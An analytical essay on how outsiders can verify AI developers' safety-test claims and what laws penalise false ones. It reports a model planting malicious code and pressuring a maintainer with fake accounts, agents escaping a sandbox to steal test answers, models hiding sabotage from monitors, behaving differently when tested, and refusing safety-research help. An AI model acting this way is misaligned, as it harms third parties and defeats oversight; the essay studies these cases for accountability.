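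Sometimes testers try hard and still cannot be confident in their results. METR is a non-profit that specialises in measuring what frontier models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If specialists with no product to sell find this difficult, a developer that reports too low a score may have made an honest mistake.

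### Whether the model behaved normally in the test

A frontier model can often detect from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, and it may then act differently. Ordinary software doesn't change its behaviour when scanned, though malicious code sometimes does. To check a claim based on safety tests, an outsider would need the model's full reasoning text, some measure of how often it recognised a test, and a comparison with its behaviour in real use. Transparency reports tend to give rates of bad behaviour, sometimes with an estimate of how often the model seemed to suspect a test. They can't include much about real use because the model hasn't been released when they are written.

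Even without this problem, clean results prove less than they seem to. Suppose Calder gives its model 300 chances to misbehave and it takes none of them. If the true rate of misbehaviour is $p$, the chance of 300 clean runs is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. By the usual standard, then, the tests rule out rates above about 1%. Lower rates can easily slip through. A model that misbehaves in one task in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing, and if it carries out a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 1,000 times a day. And the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they are not if the model recognises them.

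The best evidence on this link comes from UK AISI's July 2026 test of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access. The model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the episode as serious, though it caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

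*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that belief mattered by recreating the situation with simulated tools, so that nobody could be hurt. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model then continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it directly about the situation.

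After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety test that only asked direct questions would have made this model look much safer than it was. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people.

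The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, which did not attack at all. Some of this improvement is probably real, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of it may come from the model's greater awareness that it might be in a safety test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains why newer models did better. Both may contribute, and outsiders could probably settle the question only with details of the training and with tests that a model can't tell from real work.

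Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might otherwise dismiss bad conduct in a test by saying the model knew it was a game. The incident is a strong argument against doing so, because Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, often on poor grounds. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants.

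A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported an experiment that changed only the user's identity and kept the tasks the same. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average, but models answered AI companies' employees more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. This complicates self-testing because a developer's testers are AI company employees. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

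UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December, from pre-deployment tests, that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore becoming a less dependable check. In another set of tests, Mythos Preview presented its work differently from its private reasoning in 65% of cases where it continued an act of sabotage already under way, compared with 5–8% for two older Anthropic models. AISI does not know why, and it lists awareness of being tested as an important limit on those results.

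One remedy is to observe the model in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it hasn't detected that they are looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. This objection is decisive for a claim about testing before release, because the samples would come too late, though they could still show whether the claim had been right.

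### Whether the company read the result fairly

To check this link, an outsider would need the dated threshold the company wrote before the test, the full results, and a record of who decided and who objected. Companies usually publish only the conclusion. The thresholds can also be vague. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, notes that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide. By contrast, when a scanner finds a known flaw in software, the flaw usually has a public severity score that the supplier didn't set, so the supplier can't easily redefine "critical", though it can still choose to ship.

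California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the first public allegation under the law concerned how to interpret a threshold in one of them. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

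OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and thought they were not ambiguous. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

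The two disagreements here need different evidence. The first is about what the framework requires, and anyone can read it and form a view. A company that discovers an ambiguity in its own rules at the moment of release has at least drafted them badly. The second is about whether the model had long-range autonomy, which depends on test evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess this ability, so it relied on substitute measures and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. An outsider would need the test records to judge, and even those might not be enough.

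Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the release that OpenAI gave the model the higher cybersecurity rating as a precaution, even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. So OpenAI interpreted this uncertain result cautiously, but interpreted another in the way that allowed the release to go ahead.

A numerical threshold makes such arguments easier to follow. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Readers can judge that explanation because both numbers are public. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A single score just under a limit could easily be chance, unlike the cluster of such readings in Gujarat.

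Even companies with good reputations face pressure to read their test results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing one of the policy's capability thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. He added that he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. He is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's decisions, but he had little to gain from describing the pressure.

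Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Revising a policy can be reasonable, since an early threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but "below our threshold" means little unless the reader knows which version of the policy the company used and when it last changed. According to Gallagher, Anthropic also has both a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner one that it wrote to satisfy SB 53. A statement that it had followed its framework could refer to either.

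Outsiders have sometimes reviewed a company's reasoning with limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Reviewers working this way can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but they can't find evidence that the company left out.

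### Whether the tested safeguards are running

Developers justify releasing many models by arguing that safeguards keep users from reaching the models' dangerous abilities. To check this, an outsider would need the settings of the live filters, a log of changes since the tests, and figures for how much of the model's activity the filters cover. System cards usually include little of this. *Blueprints of Trust* found in 2025 that most cards concentrated on the model and left out the security controls around it, such as access checks, isolation, activity logs and limits on use.

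The software form's clause on multi-factor authentication is a fair comparison because an inspector can check it against a build server's current settings. Outsiders can test the filters on a public AI model by trying to get past them, but they can't do this for the controls on models that a company uses only internally.

OpenAI uses an automated system to watch its own AI agents for signs of misaligned behaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in summer 2026 in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined the system as it stood on 21 July. They could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

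*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators estimated OpenAI's monitoring system could review between 75% and 94% of the activity of agents running on the company's strongest models. When the evaluators began their review, the system did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they have not verified this. A week after their report, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers of automated review followed by human responders.

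If OpenAI had signed a statement in June that it monitored its internal agents, the statement would have been broadly true. But a reader would probably not have guessed that up to a quarter of the strongest models' activity might be unmonitored. The percentage of activity monitored would have been much more informative, and OpenAI's staff were far better placed than outsiders to calculate it.

Tests can also differ from real use in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that when Mythos 5 attacked the software project, it was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Switching them off is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but the result then describes a system customers never use, and a separate test has to show what the safeguards would have stopped.

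### What companies publish and what they promised

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how far their public disclosures show that they kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

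A company that scores zero here may still have excellent security for its weights and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The study measures how much an outsider could confirm, which matters more to a reader who has only the company's word. It therefore recommends that companies that make public commitments disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

The *AI Safety Index* is broader. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

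| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

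The risk assessment column is the most relevant because it covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation and outside testing. No company scored above C+. The panel told four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework. xAI has one, but its first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the deadline xAI had set itself.

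Experts chose their own weights within each area when grading, so a different panel could have ranked the companies differently, especially those with scores as close as Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's survey, for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence, and for a company's stance on regulation, so a company could test its models very well and still lose marks on all three. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. This may be because more careful companies are more open or because the index rewards openness itself, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

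The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Its index is therefore a good guide to how much companies declare and how sound their declared practices look to experts, but not to whether those declarations are true. A company that invented a thorough testing programme and described it well would get a higher grade.

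### When outsiders looked and found little wrong

In March 2026, before the exercise at OpenAI, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new weaknesses, but METR (2026) concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This is close to an ideal test of a company's statement because someone with inside access compared the statement with the systems it described, though he examined only part of those systems and did so with the company's cooperation.

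Souly and colleagues tested four models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two of the models often refused to help with it.

Developers have also disclosed results that made them look bad. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. It worked with AISI on the investigation and agreed to share its findings, and each published its own analysis. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had also broken into outside companies' systems, after a test environment that should have been sealed was mistakenly connected to the internet.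 It has given METR wide access to investigate them.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from these disclosures. It argues that the public knows about the failures only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have found them. Both authors support the FRONTIER Act, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification. The argument slightly overstates the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the intrusion and could have gone public. It fits the Anthropic incidents better, because nobody detected those when they happened.

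Companies have also given outsiders access that led to unwelcome conclusions. Several developers shared models and non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the developers' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

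These cases are decent evidence that the companies involved do not simply hide bad news. They are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because these companies chose to let outsiders in. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not even return a questionnaire.

### False claims and weak tests

A statement about a safety test can mislead because the company knows it is false, or because the company believes it but the test was inadequate. The same sentence from Calder could mislead in either way at every link.

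| Link | A false statement | An honest statement that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Calder knows that it released a different model from the one it tested | Calder believes that a late round of training changed little, and is wrong |
| Elicitation | Calder reports ten attempts per task but made one | Calder made ten attempts, but with poor tools |
| Behaviour | Calder reports no sign that the model recognised the tests, although its staff saw several | The model recognised the tests and nobody noticed |
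| Threshold | Calder raised the threshold after seeing the score and backdated the change | Calder sincerely reads an unclear rule in its own favour |
| Safeguards | Calder states that a filter is running after switching it off | The filter misses some of the traffic and nobody has measured how much |

A signature can affect only the problems in the middle column, because signing doesn't improve the tools or stop a model from recognising a test. Most of the problems that outsiders have documented belong in the right-hand column or somewhere between the two. OpenAI's monitoring had a gap in coverage, but the company hasn't been shown to have lied about it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a rule meant and whether substitute tests were good enough. xAI openly explained why it released a model that scored above its limit, so the complaint is that it broke a promise. Of these cases,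 Google's account of Deep Think is the most likely to have been untrue, but even that is unproven. These cases don't show that lies are rare, because a successful lie about a confidential test would probably stay hidden.

Signatures would help most at the first and last links, where someone at the company knows the answer or could look it up. An engineer at Calder can compare the hash of the model it tested with the hash of the one it released, and can check whether a filter is on. If the company had to sign for those two facts, a false answer would be hard to excuse as a misunderstanding. The threshold is a mixed case, because the date Calder set it is a fact but the threshold's meaning may be open to argument. A signature helps least with elicitation and behaviour. Calder's head of testing can sign that the team made ten attempts at each task and saw no sign that the model had recognised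 the tests. That statement would still be true if Calder 3 solved only 15 tasks because it was holding back.

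## What happens when a declaration is false

Nobody inspected the companies that signed the software form, but signing it falsely still carried a legal risk. A signed statement shows what a company claimed and when, so anyone who later obtains the company's records can compare them with it. The penalties for false software statements come from two general federal laws much older than the form, while those for AI come mostly from new laws for frontier developers. Fines under the new laws can be tiny compared with what a company might gain by lying.

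### The laws behind the software signature

CISA warns in the privacy notice at the front of the form that wilfully giving false or misleading information may be a crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code. Section 1001 covers false statements to the federal government, even unsworn ones, and an offender can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the statement was false, that it could have influenced a government decision, and that the person knew both that it was false and that lying was unlawful.

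The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" makes such a case harder to prove. Suppose the head of engineering at Tern's competitor, whose staff reach the build server with only a password, signs the form. A prosecutor could easily show that the server lacked a second login step, but would also need evidence that the signer knew this, such as an e-mail from a colleague.

The False Claims Act is the more realistic threat. Congress passed it in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the Union Army. It is a civil law, so the government only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" covers a company that knew the truth, deliberately avoided learning it, or recklessly disregarded it. It does not cover honest mistakes or ordinary carelessness.

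An executive who told staff not to report problems and then signed the form could therefore be liable even without knowing about any particular problem. The executive's lawyers would argue that the statement was literally true because it covered only what the executive knew. The government would reply that the phrase implies some attempt to find out. No court appears to have decided this question for the Common Form. The government's reading seems better, because the other would make it safest for signers to ask no questions.

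In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on whether a lawyer can later find a reasonable interpretation that makes the statement true. A supplier that sincerely read "the greatest extent feasible" generously would have a decent defence, but one that privately thought its provenance records fell short could not avoid liability by offering that reading at trial.

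The other decision, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), concerns materiality. If the government keeps paying a company despite knowing about a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach did not matter to the government. Suppliers could point out that the Defense Department ran software for which it had no forms, and that agencies could accept a plan instead of a full attestation. They would probably also quote Vought's description of the scheme as "unproven", though he wrote that after most of the forms had been signed.

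A company that loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim, such as an invoice. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, usually 15–25% if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25–30% if it does not. This gives insiders a financial reason to report false declarations that an agency never checked.

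### Illumina and SolarWinds

No public case appears to have penalised anyone over the Common Form itself. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the signatures were honest, because agencies did not have to collect forms until June 2024, and insiders' lawsuits start under seal and can stay secret for years. The usual time limit for bringing a case is six years, so a supplier that signed falsely in June 2024 could still face one in 2030, even though OMB has dropped the mandate. Executive Order 14144 encouraged officials to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General, but CISA never checked any attestations under the order.

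The nearest case involved Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations about the software on machines it had sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The Justice Department alleged that Illumina had not built security into the software's design and development and had given its product security staff too few resources. It also alleged that the company had falsely represented that the software met cybersecurity standards, including NIST's. A former Illumina director brought the lawsuit and received $1.9 million.

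The department's position was that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. That is important for self-attestation, because it means that a company can be liable for a false claim about its process even if nothing has gone wrong with the product. But Illumina did not admit liability, and the settlement came before any court had ruled on what the standards required. The company's revenue was over $4 billion a year, so it agreed to pay less than it took in on an average day. (Its federal sales were a small part of that revenue, and the damages depend on those.)

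In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over a public statement about the company's security. The "Security Statement", on the company's website since 2017, described its secure development practices, strong passwords and strict control over who could access its systems, among other things. The SEC cited internal messages and presentations to allege that staff had known for years that the statement was untrue.

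In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement continue. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the passages on access controls and passwords were false. He dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements too general for an investor to rely on.

The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, which means it cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid the SEC anything.

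The 2024 ruling is still useful because it shows which statements the SEC could still challenge. A company can look up who is able to log in to a system, so the SEC could check that claim against internal records. "We take security seriously" is too vague to disprove. Companies can respond by making their claims true, but making them vaguer is easier. CISA allowed some of this vagueness when it softened the form, and a frontier developer that writes its own framework and transparency report has much more freedom to be vague.

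### What the AI laws forbid

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, large developers also may not misstate whether they are complying with their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to formal reports, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It lacks the word "knowingly", but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

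That exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose Calder's head of testing sincerely believes that one attempt per task is adequate elicitation. Calder would meet the good-faith requirement, but the state could argue that the belief was unreasonable. Calder would answer that there is no agreed standard and that other companies do much the same.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) penalizes large developers up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but does not face this fine. Failing to follow one's own framework is a separate violation, so a large developer that skipped a promised test and then claimed to have run it might owe up to $2 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

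The bill was tougher before its final amendments. A committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists amendments that added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. An earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had tied fines to the cost of a model's computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximums as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

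New York's governor announced in December 2025 that the state's attorney general could fine large developers for false statements or missing reports under the RAISE Act. Fines would be capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so neither state has enforced its law.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill still in committee in September, is narrower than SB 53 in one way and harsher in another. The version the U.S. House of Representatives published in July would forbid a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression in a transparency report. Calder could not, for example, truthfully report the four hacking tests its model passed and leave out the one it failed. Unlike SB 53's ban, the bill's ban doesn't cover what a company says elsewhere.

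The bill has the same good-faith exception, which might protect a company that was deliberately vague about a biological test to avoid helping criminals. Otherwise the exception seems redundant, since a developer can hardly make a statement in good faith while knowing it to be inaccurate.

The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts separately. It is unclear how this would apply to a false report. The government could argue that the violation continues for as long as the report stays on the company's website, while the company could argue that it made the statement only once, at publication. The clause also does not specify what a developer must do if it believed its report at publication but learned a month later that it was false. Congress could settle both points by requiring developers to correct a report within a fixed time.

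A separate rule would apply to "very large" developers, which must report to the government after each IVO assessment. They could face the same daily fines for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report. This rule does not include the word "knowingly" or a good-faith exception.

| | False Claims Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | False statements material to a claim for federal money | Statements about catastrophic risk and about following one's own framework | Statements in transparency reports |
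| State of mind | Knew, avoided knowing, or was reckless | Good-faith, reasonable statements are exempt | Knowing; same exemption |
| Maximum | Three times the government's loss, plus a sum per claim | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue | Justice Department or an insider | State attorney general | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Insider's share | 15–30% | None | None in its penalty clauses |

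### Protection for insiders

SB 53 protects some insiders but, unlike the False Claims Act, does not pay them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may not stop a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering public health or safety, or has broken the law. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that developers must give these employees a notice of their rights, which the employees acknowledge every year. Someone who reports a concern through the company's internal channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation.

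Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed which workers are protected. The criticism is partly fair. Calder's head of testing is covered, but an engineer who happens to notice that a safety filter is off may not be, and a contractor Calder hires to attack its safeguards is not. But "illusion" overstates the problem, because the covered employees are the ones most likely to know whether a statement about safety tests is true. As PolicyRisk notes, the new protections also add to California's existing ones, which cover a wider group of workers.

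New York's general labour law already protects former employees and individual contractors who report dangers or illegal conduct. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. The state has not announced any action over the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because a late amendment limited some reportable incidents to those causing harm. Ziosi and co-authors argue that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

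California acted under older laws instead. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

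Much of the complaint concerns allegedly false declarations. It alleges that OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments were misleading, because the company did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

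OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). That may be true, but it doesn't address the allegation that the company's assurances were misleading. The court has not yet ruled on that allegation.

The Unfair Competition Law may be more effective than SB 53 against false statements. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that the company knew it was false, and there is no good-faith exception. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. An unfair competition claim can also be based on breaches of other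 laws, so the state might still use SB 53 in the OpenAI case.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). The case mostly concerns harm to users, such as self-harm, rather than tests for catastrophic risks. At the federal level, Duball mentions reports in the autumn that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The commission can act against deceptive claims, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

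### When the False Claims Act reaches a lab

The False Claims Act protects only the government's money, so it would apply to a lab that sells to federal agencies or takes federal grants. Even then, the false statement has to matter to a payment. If Calder publishes a misleading transparency report for the public, it has not claimed any government money. But if it attaches the report to a bid, or signs a contract that requires it to follow its safety framework, each invoice could become a false claim.

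The damages also depend on the contract price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Tripling damages that small would not deter a false statement, although the penalties per claim would still apply. Military contracts are much larger. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a false statement that was material to one of those could cost a company hundreds of millions. But the damages would still reflect what the department lost, not the risk to everyone else, and the law would not apply to a lab that told the same lie but sold nothing to the government.

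### When a penalty deters

A company that thinks only about money will be deterred from making a false claim if

$$p \times F > G$$

where $p$ is the chance that someone proves the claim false, $F$ is the penalty, and $G$ is what the company gains by making it. The chance of proof is lower than the chance of discovery, because someone has to notice the problem and then show what the company knew. If each of those steps succeeds half the time, $p$ is only 25%. The figures in the following two examples are illustrative.

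A software supplier needs six months to add a second login step to its build server. If it signs now, it can sell $1 million of software to agencies in the meantime, at a profit of $200,000. If it waits, it loses those sales. Suppose a court treats the whole $1 million as the government's loss. Triple damages would be $3 million, and six monthly invoices at $20,000 each would add $120,000. The supplier is deterred if

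$$p > \frac{200{,}000}{3{,}120{,}000} \approx 6.4\%$$

Lying is profitable if the chance of proof is 3%, which makes the expected penalty about $94,000, but not if the chance is 10%, which raises it to $312,000. In practice the penalty might be lower, because the agencies received working software and the government often settles for less than triple damages. If the supplier paid $2 million in total, the chance of proof would have to be above 10% to make lying unprofitable.

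Calder's testers want 30 more days to test Calder 3 properly. If the company releases the model now and falsely states that it has finished testing, it earns an extra $3 million a day, or $90 million in total. The next table shows how likely proof of the false statement would have to be for the expected fine to equal that gain, if the fine were set at the maximum. The figure for the vetoed 2024 bill is based on a computing cost of $1 billion for the model.

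| Fine | Maximum | Chance of proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fine under SB 53 | $1 million | None is high enough |
| One fine under SB 53 before the amendments | $10 million | None is high enough |
| 10% of computing cost (2024 bill) | $100 million | 90% |
| $1 million a day for 120 days | $120 million | 75% |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 25% |

A single $1 million fine would not deter Calder even if the state were certain to catch it. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the minimum for a large developer under SB 53, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. Daily fines can deter if the false statement stands for long enough. If the state had a 10% chance of proving the statement false, it would have to stand for 900 days for the fines to deter Calder. If Calder withdrew the report after a month, it would owe at most $30 million, a third of what it gained.

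The supplier faces a more serious threat than the lab because triple damages grow with the sales that the false statement made possible, while a fixed fine stays the same however much the lab gained. Tying the fine to revenue or computing cost would partly fix this. Making false statements easier to prove, for example through audits, would also help, but not if the maximum fine stayed at $1 million for the whole violation.

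### Reputation, lawsuits and insiders

One objection to this calculation is that a fine is only a small part of what a company caught lying loses. Customers may leave, and investors and victims may sue, which mainly raises the penalty. Insiders may also expose lies that no regulator would find, which raises the chance of proof.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Calder's false statement becomes known, and that it would then lose $300 million in business. The expected loss is $60 million. Adding a 10% chance of daily fines for 120 days brings it to $72 million, still less than the $90 million gain. If more insiders came forward and raised the two chances to 30% and 20%, the expected loss would be $114 million, and lying would no longer be profitable. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the potential damage to a company's reputation can matter more than the fine and still not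 be enough to deter a lie that is unlikely to come out.

It is hard to know whether customers would leave. They mostly buy a model for what it can do, and many of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers. A bank that uses Calder 3 to write software may not care much how many biology tests the model passed. xAI openly released a model that scored above the company's own limit for dishonesty, which suggests it did not expect to lose much business as a result. A company that markets itself on safety has more to lose.

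Lawsuits tend to follow visible harm. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, who sued after the intrusion became public and the share price fell. Without the intrusion, they would have had no loss to sue over, even if every word of the Security Statement had been false. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a false safety claim contributed to $50 billion of damage, a lab worth $5 billion could pay at most a tenth of it.

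In November 2026, four advocacy groups tried to sue without waiting for harm of that kind. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking the same California law that Bonta used. The groups want a court order rather than money, since private plaintiffs can't collect damages under that law. They also have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult.

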